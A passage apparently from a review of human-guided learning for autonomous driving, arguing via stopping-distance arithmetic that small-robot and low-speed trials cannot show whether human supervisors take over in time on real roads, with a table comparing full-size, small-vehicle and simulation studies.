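The small robots move too slowly to test how well people take over on a road. Suppose a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and begin braking, and the vehicle then slows at 6 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second, it travels

1.5v + v²/12

metres before it stops. This is about 0.7 metres for a robot moving at 0.45 metres per second, 5 metres for a car at 10 kilometres per hour, and 37 metres for a car at 50. In the last case, the car covers 21 metres before the brakes do anything. A supervisor who is always in time with the robot could easily be too late in the car.

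The full-size tests that trained on takeovers avoided most of this danger. Kendall and colleagues kept their car below 10 kilometres per hour. Kelly and colleagues tested their novice around simulated cars, so a late takeover could not have caused a crash with a real one. Both precautions were sensible, but the tests don't show whether a person in traffic can repeatedly take over from a bad novice in time.

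The fleet recordings show people taking over on public roads thousands of times. But those drivers were supervising systems that could already handle most ordinary driving, whereas the novice in the early rounds of HG-DAgger may make mistakes every few seconds. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Wang and Zhou report what share of takeovers ended in a crash, so readers cannot calculate a success rate for human supervision from their recordings either.

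The Shanghai intervention illustrates what such a rate would have to count. The neighbouring driver also helped prevent a collision by abruptly abandoning the lane change, so recording the event only as a successful takeover would overstate the supervisor's role.

Researchers could measure takeovers more safely on a closed track with soft targets, raising the speed in steps and introducing mistakes the supervisor does not expect. They would need to record when each mistake began, when the supervisor took over, how close the car came to the target, and whether the two collided. The tests would also show how much the supervisor's corrections change with speed.

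The table groups the main trials by the kind of vehicle that did the driving in the test.

| Test vehicle | Study | Setting and speed | Source of corrections | Amount of testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-size car** | Kelly and colleagues | MG-GS; simulated road and parked cars | Human expert, with a separate safety driver | About 1 km per method | No collisions for HG-DAgger, one each for DAgger and cloning |
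| | Kendall and colleagues | Renault Twizy; private road, up to 10 km/h | Safety driver's takeovers ended episodes | 250 m road | No disengagements for the best policy |
| | Cao, Jiang and colleagues | Experimental car; 2022 Winter Olympics | Learned from the car's driving data | Road demonstration | Matched or outperformed the default policy |
| | *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* | Real autonomous vehicle | Human guidance before deployment | Deployment after simulation | Reported as successful |
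| | Li, Chen and colleagues | AITO M9; public roads in Shanghai | Simulated rewards, not takeovers | About 200 km | No disengagements, against one before retraining |
| **Small vehicle** | Spencer and colleagues | One-tenth-scale car; right turn | Human | 24 training rounds | Consistent turn after 311 expert samples |
| | Sun and colleagues | One-tenth-scale racing car | Program, in simulation | One track | About 38 m for both EIL and HG-DAgger; no full lap |
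| | Peng, Liu and Zhou | Delivery robot and four-legged robot; corridor and car park | Human with a joystick | 20 trials per task | 80–100% success |
| | Hu and colleagues | Indoor ground robot; about 0.3–0.5 m/s | Expert not identified | 80 runs per method | SAGE 80 successes, HG-DAgger 70, Wu, Zhou and colleagues' method 67 |
| **Simulation only** | Wu and colleagues (Hug-DRL and PHIL) | CARLA | People for Hug-DRL, a program imitating people for PHIL | 26 tests for Hug-DRL, 50 per scenario for PHIL | Hug-DRL succeeded in every test; PHIL nearly completed both courses on average |
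| | Li, Peng and Zhou (HACO) | MetaDrive and CARLA | Human | Maps or towns not used in training | 83% success in MetaDrive, 35% in CARLA |
| | Yang and colleagues | Simulated scenes from real bus routes | Disengagements selected the cases | More than 2,500 cases | Score rose from 44.6 to 69.7 |
| | Ren and colleagues | Reconstructed scenes from production cars | Drivers and safety testers | 587 scenes | Success rose from 70.9% to 81.6% |
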